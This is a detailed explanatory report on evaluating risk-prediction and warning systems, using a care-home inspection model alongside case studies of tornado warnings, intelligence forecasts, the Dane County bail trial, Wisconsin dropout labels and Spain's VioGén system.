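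A review of forecasting research, fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, found that training in comparison classes and base rates makes forecasters more accurate. In one study of geopolitical forecasts, untrained people were 36% more accurate than random guessing and people with an hour's training were 41% more accurate, a modest gain for little effort.

A group of similar warnings should be defined only by features that officials knew when the warning arrived. For example, Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has met its lead-time goal for the most destructive tornadoes since 2008, although weaker ones, 97% of the total, bring the overall average below the goal. This is important for judging the service, but it doesn't help someone decide how much to trust a new warning, because surveyors rate a tornado's strength from the damage it leaves. Similarly, the official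 could not have put home 4417 in a group of "homes where residents later died" on 1 July.

The inspectorate should also choose its groups before it looks at the outcomes. Otherwise, with 40 inputs to choose from, an official can nearly always justify a visit by picking a group of similar homes where the warnings were mostly right, or justify skipping it by picking a group where they were wrong.

When a group has few warnings, analysts can blend its record with the overall one. Suppose the model has issued 12 warnings about homes run by charities, and four (33%) were borne out. An analyst might add 20 imaginary warnings at the overall precision of 14%, of which 2.8 would be borne out. The blended estimate is then 6.8 out of 32, or 21%. If 40 of 120 warnings had been borne out, the same calculation would give 31%, because the imaginary warnings have less effect on a longer record. Analysts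 choose the figure of 20 by judgement, though with enough data they can estimate it from how much precision varies between groups.

Repeated warnings can make a record seem to contain more independent evidence than it does, because several false alarms at one home may share a cause. Mandel and Barnes avoided a simple form of this problem by entering a forecast only once when a report repeated it. An inspectorate that wants to measure the precision of third flags should include only one such flag from each home.

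### When the model changes

When version 3.2 of the model replaced version 3.1 in April, it had no track record. Staff can build one quickly by running version 3.2 on the input snapshots saved in earlier quarters. This is a fair test only for outcomes the developers did not use to build version 3.2, since a model that has learned from an outcome will seem to predict it.

Running both versions side by side for a few quarters is slower but safer. Suppose both flag the same 900 homes, and each also flags 240 that the other does not. Staff can't use the 900 shared homes to tell which version is better, so they compare the two sets of 240. If 45 of version 3.2's extra homes fail and 30 of version 3.1's do, the new version is probably better, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally good.

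A new threshold also interrupts the record, but staff can recalculate past results from the logged scores.

The National Weather Service's scores have a similar break in October 2007, when it stopped issuing warnings for whole counties and changed its scoring method. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) reports that in 2005 it detected 75% of tornadoes with 13 minutes of lead time, and that 77% of its tornado warnings were false alarms. In 2006 detection and lead time were the same and false alarms rose to 79%, according to the National Weather Service's *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures*. Because of the 2007 changes, comparing these figures directly with later ones can't show whether forecasters improved.

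The Department of Commerce's *Appendix B* solved part of the problem by adding "county-based" to the names of the old measures. But the department kept the old definition of lead time in its public documents after the calculation had changed, which led to the mismatch that Bewley and colleagues found. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) compares the two periods by following measures whose meaning had not changed, such as the share of tornadoes that had a warning in advance, from 1986 to 2016. The inspectorate could do the same with the share of failing homes that the model had flagged at any time in the previous six months, which staff can calculate for every version.

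Someone also has to compare the warnings with what happened. NOAA's research arm listed ten tornado projects that had gone into use since 2020, but Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had not measured whether any of them improved its warnings. Officials said the agency lacked the expertise to do so.

### How little a short record proves

Suppose all five of the model's warnings in one district were false alarms, and the local inspector concludes that the model doesn't work there. Even if its precision in the district is the usual 14% and the outcomes are independent, the chance of five false alarms in a row is 0.86⁵, or 47%. Twenty in a row would be much more surprising, with a chance of about 5%.

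These are the chances of an unbroken run of false alarms for a poor model, the usual one and a good one:

| False alarms in a row | Precision 5% | Precision 14% | Precision 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 47% | 17% |
| 10 | 60% | 22% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | 5% | 0.1% |

The poor model is only 1.6 times as likely as the usual one to produce five false alarms in a row, so five should hardly change the inspector's opinion. It is about seven times as likely to produce twenty in a row. Statisticians commonly rule out a precision only if it would produce the observed run of false alarms less than 5% of the time. By that standard, five false alarms are compatible with any precision up to 45%.

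A short run of successes is also weak evidence. If three of a district's first five warnings are correct, its measured precision is 60%. But among several hundred districts with a true precision of 14%, a few will start this well by luck, and those are the districts people hear about.

If 14% of a hundred independent warnings proved correct, the model's true precision would probably be between about 7% and 21%. With all 1,140 warnings, the range would narrow to between 12% and 16%. The inspectorate can therefore learn the model's national precision from one quarter's warnings, once their six months are over, but may need years to learn its precision in one district.

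The calculation changes if the outcomes are not independent. If all five warnings concern one home and a single harmless cause could explain them all, they will tend to be all true or all false, and the chance that all five are false is closer to 86% than to 47%. Five false warnings of this kind are even weaker evidence against the model as a whole, although they may be good evidence about that home.

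### Wars and other rare events

A foreign ministry that issued two warnings of war a year would need ten years to collect twenty, and by then the analysts, the methods and the governments concerned would have changed. Twenty cases are also too few to calculate a useful precision. The ministry can instead score the many smaller forecasts the same analysts make.

Mandel and Barnes checked forecasts by the Middle East and Africa team in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit against events. They found 3,881 judgements in reports from March 2005 to December 2011, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Analysts had given 1,943 of these a probability on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10. These probabilities appeared only in internal versions of the reports. After removing forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few other cases, they had 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts.

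The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The care-home model's score of 0.0166 is lower, but a low score was easier to achieve on its task. Giving every Canadian forecast the base rate would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on that by 69%, while the care-home model improved on its own base-rate score by 15%. When the researchers added back the unclear cases, counting their outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the balance of evidence, the analysts' Brier score rose only to 0.090.

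The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes tried moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the scale, for example from 75% to 90%. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new ones. It also turned 90% into 100%, and officials should not want a forecast of war stated as certain. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

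Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, later examined 3,622 forecasts made with words such as "likely". They could translate 2,013 of these into numerical probabilities and score them. The scored forecasts were well calibrated but again too cautious. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so few others could run such a check.

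Vague wording is one obstacle to scoring warnings. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock said at a June conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

Good scores on ordinary forecasts don't guarantee good warnings of disasters such as invasions. The 0.240 reference score implies that the events in the Canadian forecasts happened about 40% or 60% of the time, so most of them were not rare. The ministry can test warnings of war somewhat better by asking for forecasts of the steps that would lead to it, such as a call-up of reservists by a given date. Those forecasts are easier to check, although a government can call up reservists and never attack.

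For the few strategic warnings, a detailed review of each case may be more useful than a score. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues that such reviews go wrong when they sort warnings into successes and failures, because people apply these labels afterwards, usually without stating a standard, and lose sight of where the process broke down. Ikani would grade three things separately, each on a five-point scale from full success to complete failure: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether decision-makers took it seriously.

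US intelligence predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in detail, and the Biden administration accepted the warning. Ikani counts this as a success even though the invasion went ahead. French and German officials heard the same warnings but remained unconvinced, partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq two decades earlier. That track record arguably came from the wrong group of warnings, since a mistaken claim about Iraqi weapons reveals little about whether analysts can interpret a military build-up on Ukraine's border.

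The same approach could help with home 4417. If the home fails in November, the model will have been right. The warning reached the official in time, but he overrode it, partly because his screen did not show that April's warning was still open. An inspectorate that recorded only "warning failure" might rebuild the model instead of fixing the screen.

However, Ikani's grades can't replace the yes-or-no outcome. They depend on the reviewer's judgement, and a single case often can't show whether the analysis was accurate. If analysts put the chance of war at 30% and no war follows, their estimate may have been right or too high, or the warning may have helped to prevent the war. Only a large set of 30% forecasts could show whether the figure was accurate. The inspectorate should record whether each event happened, and add Ikani's three grades for the few cases serious enough to need a full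 review.

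## Judging warnings that officials acted on

A warning about a care home can lead to a visit that prevents the failure the model predicted. Staff who check the warning six months later will then find no failure and record a false alarm. This problem doesn't arise with tornado warnings, because they have no effect on the tornado.

Suppose inspectors visit all 1,140 flagged homes and prevent 60% of the failures among them. Of the 160 flagged homes that would have failed, 96 recover and 64 still fail. Precision drops from 14% to 5.6%, although the model hasn't changed. The detection rate also drops, because the 40 missed homes still fail and now make up a larger share of all failures.

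| Failures that visits prevent | Flagged homes that fail | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 14% | 80% |
| 30% | 112 | 9.8% | 74% |
| 60% | 64 | 5.6% | 62% |
| 90% | 16 | 1.4% | 29% |

The model appears less accurate when inspectors prevent more of the failures it predicts. An inspectorate with the results in the bottom row might switch the model off, and failures would then rise from 56 to 200. The scores would also seem badly calibrated. If visits prevent 60% of failures, visited homes with a 15% score would fail only 6% of the time, and an analyst might lower scores that were right. Developers who retrain the model on these outcomes would build the same mistake into the next version.

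Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that public bodies should evaluate the decisions and outcomes that follow a prediction as well as the prediction itself. The inspectorate therefore needs to know whether a home would have failed if nobody had acted and whether acting on the warning helped, and it can't learn either from a list of failures.

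### Warnings that cause the failure they predict

Acting on a warning can also cause the predicted failure, even when enforcement orders don't count as failures. Suppose the inspectorate publishes its flags, and some sound homes fail because families move residents away, agency nurses turn down shifts and banks refuse loans. If this happened to 49 of the 980 wrongly flagged homes, and nobody prevented any other failures, 209 of the 1,140 flagged homes would fail. Precision would rise to 18%, but only because the warnings had caused those 49 failures.

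Both effects can occur together. If visits saved 96 homes and bad publicity ruined 96 others, staff would count 160 failures and a precision of 14%, the same as if everyone had ignored the warnings. A steady track record is therefore not evidence that the warnings had no effect.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Scoring only the warnings that officials ignored may not solve the problem. The warning about Home 4417 would count because the official decided against a visit, but he did phone the home, and even a phone call might prompt a manager to fill a gap in the night rota.

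Officials don't ignore warnings at random, so the warnings they ignore can give a misleading estimate of a model's precision. Suppose a model flags 1,140 homes, and inspectors visit 700 and skip 440 that they have good reason to think are safe. If 22 of the 440 fail, the ignored warnings have a precision of 5%, even though 14% of all the flagged homes would have failed without visits. The low figure partly reflects the inspectors' skill in choosing which homes to skip. If they chose badly, the ignored warnings would make the model look better than it is.

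The official's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains it with American bail hearings. A judge can release someone on a signed promise to return to court, or require a cash deposit first. If the judge requires cash, nobody will know whether that person would have committed a crime if released on a promise alone. Similarly, once a child is in foster care, social workers cannot find out what would have happened at home.

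Once officials have acted on a warning about a home, the inspectorate can't observe what would have happened if they hadn't, even if it waits longer or defines the event more carefully. It has to estimate that outcome from other homes, or look for evidence at the home before anyone intervenes.

### Recording what inspectors find

The easiest remedy is to record the conditions inspectors find on arrival as well as the final outcome. An inspector might find three residents without their prescribed medication and no nurse on duty at night. If the home then hires a nurse and nobody comes to harm, the final entry will be "no serious failure", but the inspector's findings still support the warning. The inspectorate could use a short scale, set in advance, from "nothing relevant" through "minor faults" and "conditions likely to lead to harm" to "harm already happening".

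Most homes have some faults, and inspectors may look harder for them at flagged homes. The inspectorate therefore needs to collect the same information from a random sample of unflagged homes, ideally using inspectors who don't know which homes were flagged. Without its random checks in 2006, the hospital regulator could not have said whether a 26% rate of overturned claims was high.

Bad conditions also do not always lead to a failure. If inspectors found conditions likely to lead to harm at 400 of the 1,140 homes, most of those 400 would still have got through the six months, since only 160 homes were going to fail. The inspectorate should report the findings and the failures separately. If it counted a warning as correct when either occurred, precision would rise for reasons unrelated to the model.

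### Hiding some of the warnings

The inspectorate can test whether warnings help by showing them for a random half of homes and hiding them for the rest. Inspectors can still visit any home. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same number of homes that would fail without a warning. Any large difference in failures afterwards is therefore probably due to the warnings.

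*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that tested a bail tool in this way in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers believed it was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either release on a signature or cash bail. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every eligible case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not influence which cases got a printout.

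Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, with 12 months of follow-up. Their data on new crimes were:

| | Score shown (948 cases) | Score hidden (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, new crime | 202 (21.3%) | 211 (22.4%) |
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 503 (53.1%) | 494 (52.4%) |
| Cash bail, so outcome of release on a signature unknown | 243 (25.6%) | 238 (25.2%) |

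Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge requires cash from someone who would otherwise offend, or releases on a signature someone who would not. The bottom row of the table makes it impossible to calculate the judge's error rate in either group, but the difference between the two rates can still be calculated. When the judge saw the score, the share of mistaken releases was 1.1 percentage points lower and the share of correct releases was 0.7 points higher. Randomisation should give both groups the same share of people who would not offend, so 0.7 points more correct releases means 0.7 points fewer unnecessary bail decisions. The judge's error rate fell by about 1.7 points, a change small enough that chance could easily explain it.

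Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data, adjusted for differences between the cases, and found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions for any of the three risks. They also compared the judge's decisions with what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool. The judge disagreed with the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and 25% after seeing it, and the tool was usually harsher. Because the tool never decided a case alone, they could only calculate a range for the difference between its error rate and the judge's. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have required cash from more people who would not have offended. Llama 3, an openly available language model, was also too harsh when they gave it the same facts. The judge had more information, including a police account of the arrest and sometimes details from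 the defence about the person's job and family.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores changed some decisions but hardly changed outcomes. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it did not. New crimes followed in 28% of cases when the court saw the score and 27% when it did not, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

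Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations but are not certain of either. The tool separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of people arrested. In that case even a perfect risk score could have reduced crime only slightly. A care-home trial could fail for the same reason if visits don't prevent failures, so the inspectorate should record visits and findings in both halves of the trial. Those records would show whether inspectors ignored good warnings or acted on them without effect.

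The weak result in Dane County is fairly typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

A trial of this kind may also misstate what would happen if officials saw every warning. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part in the trial that Imai and colleagues analysed. A judge who sees scores in half of cases might ignore them all to treat cases consistently, or learn the pattern in the scores and apply it to cases without one. Either would shrink the measured difference. A judge who sees scores in every case might rely on them more, or pay them less attention because too many people are scored as high risk. One solution is to vary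 the share of warnings shown to each inspector, but this requires many inspectors.

Each home should stay in the same half for the whole trial, because the model may flag it more than once. If the inspectorate shows an inspector April's flag and hides July's, she will remember April's. Inspectors should also not tell managers that the model flagged their home, because a frightened manager might make changes without a visit.

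The trial would give a clear answer only if the warnings had a large effect. Each half would have about 570 flagged homes, 80 of which would fail if the warnings changed nothing. If the warnings led to visits that cut failures to 32, the benefit would be obvious. But if the visits cut failures only to 72, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

In January 2020, Dane County began printing scores for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final results of its trial came four years later. Before an inspectorate runs a trial, it should decide what to do with the model while waiting for the results, and which results would lead it to stop using the model.

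### Comparing cases just above and below the threshold

If the inspectorate cannot hide warnings, it can compare homes that scored just above the warning threshold with homes that scored just below it. A home with a score of 0.051 is hardly riskier than a home with 0.049, but only the first gets a warning. A clear difference in failures between the two groups would suggest that the warning had an effect.

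Since 2012 Wisconsin has run a dropout warning system that scores middle-school students on their chance of finishing high school on time and labels each one low, moderate or high risk. High schools mostly use the labels to decide which new students to help first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known. The labels sorted students well. Of the students labelled low risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk.

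If staff scored the high-risk labels as predictions that students would not graduate on time, more than two thirds would count as false alarms. This figure does not show how many of those students graduated because a school helped them. Perdomo and colleagues say a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy", meaning a student who gets one should become more likely to graduate.

To test this, they compared students within a hundredth of a point of the line between moderate and high risk. They used only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, which left 1,888 students. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no gain. A gain of five points would be valuable, since it is about the gap in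 graduation rates between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles in the state.

Critics have given more weight to the possibility that the warnings did no good. The model took account of students' race, and García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, used the study to argue on civil-rights grounds that a public body needs to show a real benefit to justify that. Wisconsin's education department was then considering changes. Some former students also objected to the labels. One said in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance". A label could well become self-fulfilling by discouraging a student or lowering a teacher's expectations.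 These interviews don't show that this happened, and the estimated effect points weakly in the opposite direction.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts, and a student's school and district predicted graduation almost as well as the full model. They calculated that choosing students by these features alone would have raised graduation rates at least as much as choosing them by individual scores. They kept this conclusion in the version published at a computing-fairness conference in 2025, but cautioned that it may not hold in places that are less segregated than Wisconsin or have a different geography.

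Other trials suggest that the help students receive matters more than whether they are labelled high-risk. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools, which found a small fall in chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues report that a programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The university combined data on students with a set programme of advice, whereas each Wisconsin school decided what to do for a high-risk student.

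The inspectorate would struggle to use this method because failures are rare. Perhaps 100 homes score just above the 0.05 threshold and 100 just below, and about five in each group would fail if nobody visited. If visits prevented 60% of failures, two homes above the threshold would fail and five below. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide almost half the time, so the inspectorate would have to combine many quarters. Even then, it would learn only about homes near the threshold, not about the 40 that score above 0.50. The method also fails if inspectors can see the scores and treat 0.049 as a warning, or if staff can adjust the inputs to push a home over the threshold.

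### Comparing strict and lenient inspectors

Some inspectors visit almost every flagged home and others visit few. If homes are assigned to inspectors more or less at random, the inspectorate can use this variation to estimate what would happen without visits. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite several studies that compared judges in this way.

Suppose one group of inspectors visits 80% of its flagged homes and another visits 30%. In the first group, 7.3% of flagged homes fail, compared with 11.5% in the second. The first group's visit rate is 50 percentage points higher and its failure rate is 4.2 points lower, so every 100 visits prevent about 8.4 failures. Without any visits, the second group's failure rate would rise by about 2.5 points to 14%, which is the model's real precision. The inspectorate can calculate this figure without hiding any warnings or refusing any home a visit.

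This works only if the two groups differ only in how often they visit. Strict inspectors may also write tougher reports or phone managers more often, and the calculation would count the effects of those actions as effects of their visits. The comparison would also be invalid if managers gave the worst homes to their strictest inspectors. The estimate for no visits also assumes that every visit prevents the same number of failures. If lenient inspectors use their few visits on the most dangerous homes, their first visits prevent more failures than later ones, and the calculation will make the model look less accurate than it is.

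### Withholding visits at random

The most direct method is to choose some flagged homes at random and not visit them. If 14 out of 100 such homes fail, the inspectorate has an unbiased but rough estimate of the model's precision. It can also measure the effect of visits by comparing these homes with the ones it visited.

The ethical objection is serious because the inspectorate would knowingly leave residents at risk in order to collect data. If visits prevent 60% of failures, about eight of the 14 failures would result from the experiment. Residents with dementia could not consent to this, and their families would probably refuse.

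The best reply depends on how many homes the inspectorate can visit. If it has staff for 700 visits and 1,140 homes are flagged, 440 will go without a visit however the homes are chosen. A lottery among homes with similar scores would not reduce the number of visits, and it is arguably fairer than letting each inspector pick. Nobody can be sure beforehand that visits help, either. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024) reports that James Greiner, who co-led the Dane County trial, said when the results came out that well-meant reforms sometimes do harm and that only credible tests can show what works. He was defending trials of reforms in general, though, and the Dane County trial withheld a score rather than protection.

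This reply doesn't justify withholding a visit that inspectors have time to make, or leaving unvisited a home where there is already evidence of harm. The inspectorate could visit all the highest-scoring homes and use the lottery only for those near the threshold. It could also visit every home in random order, and compare failures among homes still waiting with failures among homes already visited. Or it could add visits to randomly chosen homes that would not otherwise get one. This takes more of the inspectors' time but deprives no home of a visit. However, it measures the effect of visits only on low-scoring homes, where few failures happen.

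### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police have a harder version of this problem. Since 2007 they have used software called VioGén to assess the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. The New York Times investigated VioGén in 2024, in an article The Star also carried. At that time, an officer would interview the woman, consult witnesses and records, and answer 35 questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon and whether the violence had escalated in the past six months. The software then rated the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

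The rating affects how much protection a woman gets. At extreme risk, she has police protection around the clock. Officers follow up within a week at high risk and within 30 days at medium risk, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Women with lower ratings mainly get phone calls. Police must also reassess the risk within 90 days of an attack, so many women have a series of ratings.

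Officers can overrule the software but accept its rating about 95% of the time. Spanish officials gave this figure to the New York Times in 2024, but the BBC traces it to a 2014 study, so it may not describe how police work now. The figure also doesn't show that officers defer to the software, because they might have reached the same rating themselves. To find out, police would have to record their own view before they see the rating, as the Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo recommends in the New York Times article.

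According to the interior ministry's figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. These are the most informative outcomes available, because women with low ratings get little protection that could distort the result. They suggest that the software can distinguish the two groups, but that an 8% risk is too high to call "negligible". The true rates are probably higher, because some women don't report a second attack.

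A woman the New York Times calls Luz received several low risk ratings in a row because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell local officers everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her rating rose to extreme. An officer who treated the earlier ratings as separate confirmations that she was safe would have counted the same omission several times.

The killings are harder to interpret. Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024. Police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén, but the ministry would not release the women's risk ratings. The New York Times found ratings for 98 of the women in judicial reports from 2010 to 2022, and 55 of those ratings (56%) were negligible or low.

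Even so, the ratings seem to have carried some information. In 2024, 83% of all active cases had one of these two ratings, so if the ratings had carried no information, about 81 of the 98 women would have had one. On these figures, women rated at medium risk or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the others, even though they had more protection. The comparison is rough because the cases come from different years and women's ratings change over time, but it shows why the number of killings at low ratings means little without the number of women who had those ratings.

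In its defence, the ministry says that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, that a different partner committed others, and that killings are too rare to predict accurately. About one in 3,300 of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 was later killed. The ministry considers it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has reduced violence. According to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to 15%.

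That fall is encouraging, but the software may not have caused it. Spain passed a major law on violence against women in 2004, and police practice, the courts and women's willingness to report may all have changed since. The same problem arises in American bail reform, where Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to separate the effect of risk scores on jail populations from the effect of prosecutors' reforms at the same time. Even if police protection caused the whole fall in Spain, officers might have protected women equally well with a simpler checklist.

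The outcomes of women with high ratings are weak evidence of whether those ratings were right. If a woman at extreme risk suffers no further attack, the police may have prevented one, or the man may never have intended one. Protection also reduces attacks among women with high ratings and hardly affects the others, which narrows the difference in attack rates between the two groups. The software could therefore be better at ranking risk than the outcomes suggest.

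A low rating can also reduce the protection a woman gets from other people. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Lobna Hemid got a restraining order in 2022, but her husband ignored it. Her brother-in-law says he asked her lawyer for help and was told that police would do nothing because her risk score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after she reported him. In such cases the rating was wrong, and it may also have made the attack more likely.

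Outside researchers have not been able to settle these questions. In 2018 the ministry did not approve a free, confidential audit of the system offered by Eticas, a group that studies the social effects of technology. Eticas then did its own audit using interviews and public records. It found that 71 women killed by partners between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse, and that those in VioGén had been rated at negligible or medium risk. The ministry dismissed the audit because it did not use VioGén's data, which the ministry had not given Eticas. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the ratings influence police and courts.

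The government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2, in January 2025. Under the new system, police provide more information, agencies can share data more easily and some women receive personal protection plans, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The overhaul was also meant to remove the lowest rating, but the BBC reported after a killing that February that this had not yet happened. Spain's Interior Ministry has since trained officers under a new instruction, told them to be especially vigilant in certain cases until 14 September, and set up a committee to review each killing.

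Removing the lowest rating makes the new figures hard to compare with the old ones. If women who would have been rated negligible are now rated low, the rate of repeat harm in the low group will fall below 14% even if nobody is safer. If the two groups were the same size, it would be 11%. The ministry would have to recalculate the old figures with both groups combined before it could claim an improvement.

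Police could not ethically withhold protection from women at high risk to test the software. They could compare women just above and below the line between low and medium risk, as long as officers don't adjust their answers to get the rating they want. They could also give extra protection to a random sample of women with low ratings, to test whether it works without taking protection from anyone. Police unions say officers are already overwhelmed and some are responsible for more than 100 women each, so the government would have to pay for more staff.

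## How much weight a repeated warning deserves

A Spanish police officer responsible for more than 100 women and an inspector with 1,140 flagged homes both have to decide how much a second warning adds to the first. A second warning can add a great deal or almost nothing, depending mainly on whether the model repeats its mistakes.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged home will fail:

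P(fail | flag) = P(flag | fail) × P(fail) ÷ P(flag)

The upright bar means "given", so P(flag | fail) is the share of failing homes that the model flags. The same rule gives the probability that a flagged home is sound:

P(sound | flag) = P(flag | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(flag)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(flag) and leaves a rule about odds:

odds of failure after the flag = odds before the flag × P(flag | fail) ÷ P(flag | sound)

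The last part is the likelihood ratio. For the care-home model it is 8, so one flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%.

The rule also applies to a second flag. The starting odds are now 8:49, and the likelihood ratio has to be calculated from homes that already have one flag. Among those homes, it is the share of failing homes that the model flags again, divided by the share of sound homes that it flags again.

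If the home has not changed and the second flag is independent of the first, a sound home flagged in April is no more likely than any other sound home to be flagged in July. The second likelihood ratio is therefore also 8, and the odds that the home is failing become 64:49, a probability of 57%. Of the homes flagged in April, the model flags 128 of the 160 failing ones again in July, but only 98 of the 980 sound ones.

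To test whether the model's mistakes in April and July are independent, an analyst has to look at failing homes and sound homes separately. Suppose 20% of the homes flagged in April are flagged again in July, compared with 10% of the unflagged ones. This difference doesn't show that the model is repeating its mistakes. It would appear even if the mistakes were independent, because more of April's flagged homes are really failing.

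### Second warnings that reuse the same data

For home 4417, 34 of the 40 inputs were the same in July as in April. Suppose that when the data are nearly the same, the model repeats its flag for 95% of failing homes and 90% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio for the second flag is then 95 ÷ 90, or 1.06, which raises the probability of failure only from 14.0% to 14.7%.

A missing second flag would be more informative than a repeated one, so an official who watches only for repeats would miss the more useful change. Of the 1,140 homes flagged in April, 106 would lose their flag in July, and only eight of those would be failing. Their probability of failure would drop to 7.5%, about half what it was.

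Most real models will fall between these two cases:

| Flagged failing homes flagged again | Flagged sound homes flagged again | Second likelihood ratio | Probability of failure after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 57% |
| 85% | 30% | 2.8 | 32% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 15% |

The second column matters most. The model in the bottom row flags more failing homes a second time than the model in the top row does, but its second flag is much weaker evidence because the model also flags most of the sound homes a second time.

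The inspectorate can calculate both percentages from its log once the outcomes are known. Until then, an official can at least check whether a repeated flag is based on new information. A July flag that follows three new complaints is stronger evidence than one based on April's complaints. A call from a nurse who works at the home is stronger still, unless she called because she had heard about the April flag.

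### Warnings after a clean inspection

Suppose inspectors visit all 1,140 homes after the first flag, find 70% of the real problems, and never report a serious problem at a sound home. They clear all 980 sound homes and, by mistake, 48 of the 160 failing ones. A cleared home therefore has a 4.7% chance of failing (48 of 1,028), a third of what it was before the visit but still more than twice the base rate.

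A clean inspection has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, because 30% of failing homes and all sound homes pass. It lowers the odds that a home is failing from 8:49 to 2.4:49, a probability of 4.7%. A fresh, independent flag multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 19.2:49, a probability of 28%. If the new flag reuses the old data, the probability rises only to 4.9%. A record that says only that the model flagged the home again after it was cleared doesn't show which of these applies.

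The 28% depends on the model being as good at detecting the problems that inspectors missed as it is at detecting others. It may not be, because a home that falsifies its medication records could mislead both the inspectors and the model. If the model flags only 40% of the failing homes that inspectors wrongly cleared, the fresh flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the probability falls to 16%.

Officials also need to know whether the model used the inspection result. If the model gave the home a high score even with the clean visit as an input, an official who lowers the score because of that visit counts it twice. A clean inspection in May is no evidence about a problem that began in June, when the manager left.

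### Repeated runs of a language model

If an inspector asks a language model about the same care home five times and gets five warnings, those warnings are not independent evidence, because the runs share a model, a prompt and a set of documents, and differ only in the random choice of words. If the model mistakes a series of deaths in end-of-life care for neglect, it will probably do so in every run.

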